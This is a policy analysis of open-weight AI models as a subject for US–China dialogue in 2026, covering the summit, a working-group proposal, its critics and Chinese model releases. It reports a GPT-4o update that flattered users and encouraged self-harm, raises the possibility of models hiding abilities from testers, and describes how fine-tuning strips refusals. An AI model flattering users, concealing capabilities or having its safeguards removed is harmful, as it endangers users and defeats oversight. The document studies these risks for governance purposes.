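# Open-weight model governance as a subject for US–China cooperation on AI in 2026

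## What open-weight models are and what the two governments agreed in May 2026

Open-weight model governance concerns whether developers put their trained AI models on the internet for anyone to download, and on what conditions. In 2026 it became a possible subject for talks between the United States and China. In May, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, though the agreement was very limited. A month later Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China that open-weight models were an unusually promising subject for that dialogue.

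### Weights, and what downloading them allows

A language model converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. The developer starts with random weights and trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, adjusting every weight slightly after each batch in the direction that would have reduced the error. After training, the weights contain whatever the model has learned about subjects such as chemistry or programming. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, describes weights as the parameters "that define a model's behaviour". The "120b" in gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, refers to the model's roughly 120 billion weights.

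An open-weight model is one whose weights its developer has posted for download. Examples include DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 from China and gpt-oss and Gemma 4 from the United States. Anyone with strong enough hardware, owned or rented, can run such a model without an account and without the developer seeing what they ask. A closed model's weights stay on servers that its developer or a cloud partner controls, and users reach the model through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets other programs send requests).

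"Open source" is an older and stricter term than "open-weight". Open-source software comes with the source code from which anyone can rebuild and change the program. The equivalent for a model would be to publish the weights, the training data and the training code, but many developers publish only the weights. The think tank Centre for Future Generations, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, therefore describes open-weight models as "not fully open-source". Many people still use the two terms interchangeably. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, write that China's models "are almost all open source", though "open-weight" would be more accurate. The difference hardly matters for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. It matters more to someone who wants to check a model, because the weights alone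 don't show what data the developer trained it on.

### Fine-tuning and the two kinds of safeguard

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It adjusts the weights in the same way as the original training but uses far fewer examples, and it costs much less because the model already has its general knowledge. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts so that it drafts in the firm's style. Someone else might fine-tune the same model on answers to requests it refuses, so that it stops refusing them.

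Closed developers sometimes sell fine-tuning as a service, and researchers have stripped safeguards that way too, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in their technical survey, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. (Casper also co-wrote the proposal in The Wire China.) But a company that runs the service can screen the training data and close the account, whereas someone who downloads a model can fine-tune it in private.

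Whether fine-tuning can undo a safeguard depends on whether the safeguard is outside the model or built into it. External guardrails run on the provider's servers. Typically, one program screens each request before it reaches the model, another screens the answer before it reaches the user, and staff review accounts for patterns of misuse. The provider may also check who its customers are. Built-in safeguards result from training and so are part of the weights. A model may have learned to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, or it may lack the knowledge because its developers removed the relevant texts from the training data.

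Only built-in safeguards are part of the weights that users download. A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, and responsible businesses may well use them, but Casper and colleagues call them "trivial" to disable because a downloader can simply not run them. Built-in safeguards are harder to remove, though often not by much. According to the technical safeguards update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), researchers have used fewer than 100 fine-tuning examples to reverse techniques meant to make open-weight models resist misuse. The Centre for Future Generations counts thousands of "uncensored" variants on Hugging Face, the main Western site for sharing models, from which users have deliberately removed the refusals. Users can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites research in which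 fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened a model's safety training.

Restoring knowledge that was left out of a model's training is harder than removing its refusals. Studies reviewed by Casper and colleagues found that filtering an entire scientific domain out of the training data gave more durable protection than filtering out content such as toxic language. However, one attempt to apply such filtering to gpt-oss did not work, and it is unclear what developers could filter out for skills like hacking, where attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any built-in safeguard, so the practical aim is to make removing safeguards laborious.

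### No recall, and open inspection

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind its chatbot. Outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could have taken down its own download page and posted a corrected version, but the copies people had already downloaded would have kept working as before.

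A more drastic case followed on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a closed model. The US government used export control rules to restrict foreign access to Fable and to Anthropic's more capable Mythos model, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. MacCarthy and Schonander treat the episode as a setback for stable American policy, which it may have been. It also showed that a government can get a closed model taken off the market within days, although such an order would not have retrieved published weights.

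Much of the caution about open release comes from this asymmetry. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats publication as the critical boundary, because anyone can then copy, modify, host and redistribute the model without the developer being able to see or influence what they do. The developer therefore has to address risks before release. A developer who can patch a model later can tolerate some error in the initial risk assessment. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accordingly concludes that open-weight models need a different margin of safety. It adds that nobody has yet specified risk thresholds for open-weight models, despite years of international talks about such thresholds.

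Publishing a model's weights also opens it to inspection. A laboratory in Beijing can test gpt-oss without asking OpenAI, and a laboratory in the United States can do the same with a Chinese model. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek R1 in early 2025 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. More recently, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, published in Just Security, takes this as evidence that American reviews of Chinese open models are feasible. Such access is a rare convenience for two governments that distrust each other, and Loke and Casper rely on it heavily.

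Inspecting open weights has two limits. First, nobody can tell what a model is able to do by reading a hundred billion numbers, so inspectors have to run it, probe it and try to break it, and they can miss a dangerous ability that no one thought to test for. Second, unless the developer shares the weights early, outsiders can begin inspecting only once the model is public. Their findings can inform the next release, but by then the published weights cannot be recalled.

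### The Beijing summit

The two governments had held one formal meeting on AI before, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, which ended without a joint statement or a common project. On 6 May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Washington and Beijing were weighing official talks and might put AI on the agenda of Trump's coming visit. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit* lists the subjects those people named as unexpected behaviour by AI models, autonomous military systems, and the use of powerful open-source tools by non-state actors, such as criminal gangs or terrorist cells. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the American side, and China had not yet named his counterpart. Reuters said in *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify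 the story.

Only the third item on that list would bring open-weight models into the dialogue, and no official of either country confirmed it at the summit. Loke and Casper acknowledge that the same is true of the whole agenda. The term "open-source tools" is also ambiguous, since it could mean open-weight models or the ordinary hacking software that has circulated freely for decades.

On 14 May, the first day of the summit, a CNBC (2026) interviewer asked Bessent about Anthropic's Mythos and hackers who might use it. Bessent answered that the three leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were making their models more powerful very quickly, and that the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking. He said they would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". He also said that the talks were possible only because the United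 States was ahead, and that it would put its own best practices and values into the arrangement and then "roll those out to the world", which is not quite joint rule-making. He added that everything the companies had done with the US government so far was voluntary.

Trump was vaguer. When reporters asked him on the flight home on 15 May what kind of guardrails he and Xi had discussed, he replied "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", and said they had also talked about "possibly working together" on them. The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* noted that the summit had produced no signed text on AI, no schedule and no working group. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* includes an exchange with Bret Baier of Fox News that could support almost any view of Trump's intentions. When Baier pressed him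 on whether guardrails would follow, Trump said "That could be", then that guardrails are hard to propose between competitors, and finally that "we want to have some guardrails".

The written American record contains even less. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May does not mention AI. It lists the outcomes of the visit as new boards for trade and for investment, 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and Chinese steps on rare earths. The omission does not contradict what Beijing announced two days later, since an agreement to talk is a minor achievement that the White House could have left out. But the drafters did include items without concrete commitments, such as a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea, so they could have mentioned an AI dialogue had they wanted to.

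The formal confirmation came from China on 19 May, when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about AI from the state broadcaster CCTV. He said the two heads of state had had "constructive exchanges" and had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI". The transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, contains one further sentence on the subject, about the duty of two leading AI powers to promote the technology's development and improve its governance. Guo gave no agenda or date and did not mention open models or non-state actors.

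At the end of May, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who had been in Beijing, gave a similar but less committal account to Mitchell (2026). She reported in *Hegseth* that he said the two countries had agreed to keep discussing whether to set guardrails together, while his own department's job was "to run the fastest". The May agreement was to hold a dialogue, and the accounts of what it would cover came from Bessent's interview and from unnamed sources in the press. Officials from the two countries kept talking, and by September they were exploring an alert system for AI incidents, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

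### Which models anyone can still keep from non-state actors

Bessent's phrase about who gets hold of a model suits models that a company keeps under its own control, as the ones he had just named were. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced that Mythos could find previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it would not release the model to the public. It instead gave access to selected organisations, eventually about 150 in 15 countries and none in China, so that they could repair their systems first. Government officials in May were worried about this model in particular, and Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported their alarm that criminals or terrorists might use it to disrupt financial markets. For a closed model, "best practices" has a fairly clear meaning: guarding the weights against theft, checking who the customers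 are, filtering their requests, and cutting off those who abuse the model. These measures all work because one company controls the copies.

None of them works on a model that is already free to download, and a criminal gang can already download DeepSeek-V4. According to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, at least seven Chinese developers now publish the weights of highly capable systems, and a protocol between governments would not remove any of them from circulation. For published models, the remaining option is mostly to protect the targets of attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists ways to do this, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA or requiring a second proof of identity at login, and warns that there is little evidence yet of how well they work against AI-enabled attacks.

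Bessent's phrase "these models" could also mean any model as strong as Mythos, whoever makes it. That reading would include open-weight models, which soon catch up with the closed frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* puts the gap at less than a year, and Loke and Casper estimate a few months. If a company anywhere publishes a model with the hacking skill of Mythos, guarding Mythos will have given defenders only that much time. A protocol that addressed this risk would have to cover the decision to publish, before the weights are released. Neither Bessent nor Guo mentioned that decision in May.

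## The case made in The Wire China, premise by premise

In The Wire China on 14 June 2026, Loke and Casper took up the subject that Bessent and Guo had left out. They propose that the two governments, without first signing a treaty, form a technical working group on open-weight models. Policy and technical experts from both countries would meet regularly, with advice from each country's leading developers, to exchange their main concerns and best practices. If the meetings went well, the group could draft shared standards for high-risk open-weight models. It might later prepare red lines for both open and closed models, meaning levels of dangerous capability or risk that no developer may cross.

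The Wire China article gives six reasons for choosing open-weight model governance as a subject for cooperation. First, researchers anywhere can check published weights, so neither government has to trust the other. Second, both governments want open models to thrive. Third, the risks cross borders along with the model files. Fourth, a serious incident would bring a public backlash in both countries. Fifth, government bodies on both sides already test open models. Sixth, the two countries have little time to settle norms, because rules that each writes alone will become harder to reconcile as the models spread.

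### Which premises matter most

Loke and Casper sum up their case with two of these premises. They write that few subjects are both technically verifiable and in both countries' interest, and that open-weight models are one of them. That is a good reason to prefer open-weight models to, say, autonomous weapons, which neither military will let the other inspect. But the working group hardly needs verification, because experts can compare worries and testing methods without checking up on each other. Verification becomes important later, when the group has written standards and each government wants to know whether the other is following them.

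The group does need a reason for each government to involve the other, and that comes from the claim that the risks cross borders. If Washington could protect Americans by regulating American developers, it would have little to discuss with Beijing. The premise would be false if a government could confine a published model to one country or keep it out of another. Loke and Casper point out that China blocks Hugging Face, yet 41 percent of the models people download from it come from Chinese companies. The figure shows only that Chinese models get out of China, not that American ones get in, though a file that anyone can copy to another site is hard to keep out.

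The verification premise would fail if competent laboratories kept reaching different conclusions about the same weights, or if models could hide abilities from their testers. Checking compliance also requires a standard, and the two countries have none for open-weight models.

### How well the other premises hold

Both governments say they want open models. The White House endorsed them in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and Chinese planners have long treated them as part of industrial strategy. Restrictions by either government would refute the premise, and by July 2026 both were at least considering them. Quartz (2026) reported that Washington was exploring limits on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, while Chinese authorities were discussing curbs on overseas access to their most capable ones. Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*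 that Xi urged countries to "encourage open source" that same month. Chinese companies have kept publishing open models.

A harder problem for the argument is that each government wants its own open models to spread, but not necessarily an open ecosystem led by the other country. Loke and Casper concede much of this. They write that Chinese policymakers value open models partly because they reduce the effect of American chip export controls, and that American officials worry about losing control of the open-model "tech stack", the layers of software and hardware on which others build. They also admit that either side may be tempted to "weaponize safety standards", for instance by designing a test that the rival's models would fail. They answer that both sides must manage the temptation and act in good faith, but they offer no mechanism to ensure this, and the two governments clashed that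 summer. On 21 July Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers if they were found to have stolen American intellectual property, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Beijing vowed to retaliate, according to Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*.

Loke and Casper support the backlash premise with an analogy, writing that open-weight AI doesn't need a "Chernobyl Moment". A backlash is plausible, but people may blame a model's country of origin more than its openness. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, describes two smaller scares of this kind in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, people in Washington argued over whether Chinese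 firms had copied American models' capabilities. When China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, Alibaba barred its staff from using it. If a criminal used a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Congress might well ban Chinese models, leaving American open-weight developers with fewer competitors. In that case, the two countries would share the risk of an attack but not the political damage.

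The claim about regulators is accurate. In 2025 China's internet regulator urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a government-affiliated think tank evaluated 15 Chinese open coding models for misuse and other risks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, has compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. But these bodies were testing and advising, and neither country had rules aimed at the distinctive features of open weights. *Beyond the Binary* found no enforceable American framework for open weights, and found that China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover open and closed models alike and deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

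The two countries' testers have also looked for different things. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), including Loke, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy and company documents collected in April 2024. The Biden administration's executive order on AI focused on how much a model would help someone build a weapon, beyond what they could already do using the internet. A Chinese state-linked benchmark put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. The gap has since narrowed. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, cites the Shanghai AI Lab's own evaluations for extreme risks, whose results Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his company's. But a participant in unofficial talks wrote in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos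 Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that Chinese policymakers and industry people still use "AI safety" to mean mostly practical matters, such as chip restrictions and content compliance. These differences weaken the claim that the two sides are already aligned, but they also give experts in a working group more to learn from each other.

The last premise, about the closing window, is difficult to test because Loke and Casper give no date. They are right that the models are improving fast. Moonshot published Kimi K3 a month after their article, and within a day it had overtaken Claude Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). It is less clear that rules become hard to change as quickly. The premise would be false if Washington and Beijing each wrote their own rules and later reconciled them without much trouble.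 If the premise is true, a plan that begins with regular meetings to share best practices may be too slow.

### Whether the subject was "underexplored"

Loke and Casper call open-weight governance "underexplored". American and Chinese experts had certainly discussed the misuse of AI by non-state actors before. Most of that discussion took place in "Track II" dialogues, in which experts meet without speaking for their governments. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run one on AI since October 2019. It had reached 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

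In February 2026 four participants published essays on this problem, collected in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. Kyle Chan opens with three proposals. First, the two countries could agree on safety guidelines for deployed models, including limits on what a model will output about cyberattacks and about chemical or biological weapons. These guidelines are meant to prevent what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which malicious users look for the least restrictive system in either country. Second, the countries could share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts. Third, they could set up hotlines in case a criminal or terrorist group attacks one country and makes the attack look like the other's work.

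The other three mostly agree with Chan and add conditions. Michael O'Hanlon warns that computers and biological laboratories lack the large physical footprint that makes weapons easier to control. Qi Haotian wants cooperation to proceed in small, separate steps and to avoid broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities, because such limits would hurt poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng compares the problem with nuclear non-proliferation, which worked by controlling scarce materials, and doubts that this method can work for a technology so cheap and easy to copy. Zheng therefore sees an agreement between the two countries as a first step toward a multilateral one.

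None of the four treats the publication of weights as a separate subject, although Chan's argument leads to it. The least restrictive system a malicious user can find is a downloaded model with its refusals removed, and Chan's first two remedies work best on models a company runs.

Much of the other earlier work has the same gap. Siddiqui and colleagues had already recommended an official subgroup on keeping advanced AI from non-state actors, but they based the common ground on preventing the theft of weights, which is irrelevant once a developer gives them away. Singer, writing for the Carnegie Endowment just before the May summit, advised the governments to start with how to test models for extreme risks and did not mention open weights. Goldsmith did address them directly in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* (2026), calling for shared norms on open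 models that could help design pathogens, though the specific recommendations concern intelligence gathering and the screening of laboratory work. So "underexplored" fairly describes the question of when a developer should publish weights, but it exaggerates how little attention misuse by non-state actors has received.

### Whether to discuss methods or rules

A month after Loke and Casper published their proposal, MacCarthy and Schonander gave advice at Brookings that seems to rule it out. They want a modest exchange of technical practice that excludes export controls, Chinese access to American models, and open-source policy.

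They envisage technical experts from government agencies meeting often to share information, plans and research. The two sides would not trade concessions. They call instead for "parallel" action, a term from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each country adopts a test or a safeguard because it thinks the step is wise, whatever the other does. Their model is the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already favoured the policy, and the diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce it.

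MacCarthy and Schonander suggest starting with three kinds of risk: help with cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and errors such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. Experts would compare how they test for these risks before release and what they do to reduce them. MacCarthy and Schonander also want senior officials and real experts in both delegations, because at Geneva in 2024 the Americans sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

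The Wire China article gives two reasons for leaving open-source policy out of US–China cooperation on AI. Chinese companies rely on open release to get their models adopted at home and abroad, so Beijing would see any pressure to restrict it as a disguised attempt to hold China back. It would also be odd for Washington to ask for restrictions when it places none on American open models and promotes them for their "geostrategic value". The article also rejects a trade in which China limits its open models in exchange for better chips. According to the article, however, discussing how to make open models more secure "would make sense", because nobody has worked out how to build safeguards that survive modification.

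Chinese commentary supports their reading of Beijing. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose views appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), favours a reciprocal exchange on evaluation methods. But Cai warns against using AI security as a pretext for treating open-source models as a security threat, and says China would not accept assessment rules that the United States defines alone. Bessent's promise in May to export American best practices was a poor way to start such an exchange.

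The two positions partly overlap. Loke and Casper don't ask Washington to pressure Beijing, and their first request, regular meetings of experts on concerns and best practices, is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. A meeting on testing methods would satisfy both. Experts could discuss how to evaluate a model as a downloader would have it, with the provider's filters removed, or how much fine-tuning a tester should try before concluding that a safeguard holds. Cai's condition of reciprocity would also be easy to meet.

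At the next stage, Loke and Casper want the group to work towards shared standards for high-risk models, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander say that the parties should not aim even for shared norms. A standard that identifies some models as too dangerous to publish is a restriction on open release. MacCarthy and Schonander do allow that red lines and release restrictions might eventually enter the dialogue, once the two sides have built some trust, so the disagreement is largely about whether to announce that goal at the start. Announcing it might deter the Chinese testers whom both pairs want to take part, but keeping quiet about it could use up the time that Loke and Casper think is short. One compromise would be for the two countries to agree on how to measure a danger while each decides how much of it is acceptable.

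Later proposals were similar. In September, Xiao recommended a joint technical working group on evaluation methods, testing before deployment and responsible release practices. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

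### The case against talking to Beijing at all

Some Americans doubt that any such talks are worth holding. Semafor asked three senators about the idea after the May summit. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, was "not sure that China is a trustworthy partner" and thought a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. Andy Kim, also a Democrat and a former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. James Lankford, a Republican, supported them, saying the two leading countries needed to discuss parameters.

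Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, makes the fullest sceptical case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (2026). McGuire agrees that both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, but argues that China's leaders worry far more about falling behind the United States, which McGuire puts about eight months ahead. In McGuire's view, they see safety talks as a way to get export controls lifted, and Chinese diplomats did complain about chips at the talks in Geneva. McGuire adds that China has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments and has never been through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, after which Washington and Moscow began to reach agreements. McGuire concludes that China would not accept serious limits on its AI, that nobody could verify them if it did, and that it would probably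 break them. McGuire instead proposes "maximum pressure", which means tightening chip controls until the American lead grows to eighteen or twenty-four months, so that China has a reason to bargain. Talks could continue in the meantime if they stick to safety.

Much of this argument concerns limits on what China develops. An agreement on publishing weights would still let Chinese companies build any model and use it at home, so it would set China back less in the race that McGuire describes. The claim that verification is impossible also applies least to open-weight models, which American laboratories can download and test. But the argument from motive still applies. Chinese developers win users abroad through open release, and Beijing has little reason to give that up for an American standard.

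Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (2026) adds historical evidence for the sceptics. China suspended a series of dialogues after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the 2023 balloon incident its military did not connect a call from the US defence secretary on a crisis line. Kimmel, also a former diplomat, asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China and six people from Track II or AI safety work to rate twelve possible subjects for talks. The former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two, nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. Across both groups, risks specific to non-state actors ranked among the top four subjects for feasibility and value combined. The sample of thirteen is small and includes several of Kimmel's own contacts, but the pessimists in it were the ones who had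 negotiated with Beijing.

The weights are already public, so Blumenthal's worry about theft applies here to knowledge about testing, which could leak. A team that explains how it got a model to help with a pathogen also shows others how to get that help. Singer would therefore let the two sides discuss how to organise such tests, but would forbid them to share the prompts that extract sensitive data or the specialist biology that testers feed into a model.

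## The leading Chinese open models and who can run them

Any US–China standard for high-risk open-weight models would apply mostly to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (Zhipu), Alibaba and MiniMax. Their largest models are bigger than almost any American open model and only a few months behind the best publicly available closed models. These models are far too big to run on a home computer, but anyone can rent the hardware and the smaller versions keep improving, so their size gives people only limited protection.

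### The Chinese model families

Most of these models use a "mixture of experts" design. Much of the network consists of parallel parts called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token, or piece of text. Developers therefore report both the total number of parameters, which determines how much memory the model needs, and the number of active parameters, which determines how much calculation each token takes.

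DeepSeek published previews of two V4 models in the first half of 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. Both came with the MIT licence, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. This standard licence lets anyone use, change and sell the models. The official V4-Pro followed on 13 August, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026). On 10 September DeepSeek (2026) introduced V4.1-Flash, which beat V4-Pro on the company's benchmarks with 552 billion parameters, about a third as many. DeepSeek began sending V4-Pro's traffic to the new model until a V4.1-Pro was ready. An update, V4.1-Flash-1017, came out on 17 October, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities*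 (2026).

Moonshot has the largest models. Its Kimi K2.5 was good enough that by March 2026 the American company behind the code editor Cursor had built its own coding model on it. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to its model card (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). Moonshot first offered K3 through its own services, then posted the weights on 27 July. K3 has its own licence. The licence for the earlier K2 was the MIT text plus a requirement that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name (quoted in Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

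In October Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer rewards an already trained model for completing tasks. It released the weights in early November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can carry out realistic jobs by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2 percent.

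Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June under the MIT licence. GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August, uses the same base model with new post-training, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. It has 753 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. GLM-5.3's licence is Z.ai's own but follows the MIT text almost word for word, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. A smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, has 321 billion parameters and the ordinary MIT licence.

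Alibaba's Qwen family covers the widest range of sizes. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, has 27 billion parameters and became popular faster than any earlier model on Hugging Face. Qwen3.8-Max, at the other end of the range, has 2.4 trillion. It launched on 3 August, when *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8* (祝, 2026) reported that Alibaba expected to publish its weights the following week. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) includes MiniMax's M1, from June 2025, in a timeline of important open models. MiniMax has since concentrated on larger models, as have Moonshot and Z.ai.

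Some strong Chinese models are closed. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has not released the weights of the main models behind its Doubao chatbot. Alibaba has released smaller Qwen models but kept some of its best ones closed, including Qwen3-Max in 2025. An agreement about publishing weights would not affect these closed models unless their owners chose to release them.

### American open models

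For most of 2026 the United States had few open models close in size to the largest Chinese ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dates from August 2025, and Google's Gemma 4 is a family of small models. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which summarises a Hugging Face report on the first seven months of the year, compares the largest original model that each country published each month. The largest Chinese model had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, depending on the month. The largest American model had fewer than 130 billion in five of the seven months. In the other two, it was Nemotron 3 Ultra from the chip maker Nvidia, with 561 billion parameters, and Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab, with 952 billion.

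American companies released many more open-weight models in the autumn. Reflection AI introduced Beam in October, and Thinking Machines followed with Inkling 2 Small in November. On 1 December Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super, and Amazon released Ergo, which has about a trillion parameters. Ergo's licence includes revenue sharing and an acceptable-use policy. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *Podcast #21*, call Ergo the best American open-weight model in some time. They put it at 38 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, with Kimi K3.1 Pro in the low 40s and GLM-5.3 perhaps in the low 30s.

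A model's country of origin is often hard to identify. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters that appeared in those seven months were adaptations of Chinese ones, and some were just conversions to another file format or chip. Even Inkling, which Thinking Machines trained itself, largely follows DeepSeek V3's architecture, according to 吴 (2026), in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*. Its first round of fine-tuning also used text generated by models including Kimi K2.5 (吴, 2026). If a Chinese model had a dangerous ability, American products could inherit it.

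### How far open models are behind closed ones

Researchers usually express the gap in months. They take an open model's score on a test and look up when a closed model first reached it. Lambert and Brand describe this method, and most published estimates seem to use a version of it. The results depend on the test, on which closed models are included, and on whether the comparison is between open and closed models or between Chinese and American ones.

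Hugging Face's autumn report, which uses a composite leaderboard called AI World, puts the gap at two to five months, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds an average gap of eight points, or about four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the gap was five points on 1 September and says it "resets every release cycle". A closed company releases a better model, an open developer nearly catches up, and the next closed release widens the gap again.

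Mozilla also made its own estimate of the lag using data from METR, which times skilled people on a set of tasks and then finds the task length at which an AI model succeeds half the time. Mozilla fitted trends to these lengths and found open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. In this fit, the length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If a closed model can do a twelve-hour job half the time, the best open model of the same date can do a job of about seven hours half the time.

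In the same fit, open models double every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This projection relies heavily on a small number of models, and the leapfrogging in Epoch's figures makes steady convergence unlikely.

Older estimates put Chinese models further behind. In January, IEEE ComSoc's *China's open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) cited an Epoch figure of about seven months, close to the eight months McGuire uses to argue for tighter chip controls. Both figures compare Chinese models with American ones, whether open or closed, which may explain part of the difference from newer estimates. Chinese models may also have made real progress since the winter.

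Rankings disagree more than the estimates in months do. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index when its weights came out, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By 1 September, closed models held the top four places and open models the next four. K3.1 Pro nearly matches the best closed model on Terminal-Bench, but it ranks only thirteenth, though first among open models, on Agent Arena, which tracks real users' sessions for signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* (2026) reports that this ranking is based on more than 17,500 sessions. Developers can train for a known benchmark more easily than for whatever users ask, so the Agent Arena ranking is probably a better guide to ordinary work.

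The comparisons probably understate the gap in two other ways. Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 and Sol as deployed systems "with fallbacks", which presumably means another model sometimes answered in their place. The rankings also leave out models that the public cannot use, such as Mythos, so a comparison with the best existing model would show a longer lag.

Open models trail closed ones in general ability by roughly four months. A government that learns of a dangerous skill in a newly and publicly released closed model could therefore expect an open model of similar general strength within about four months, although a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, may arrive sooner or later.

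### What the adoption figures count

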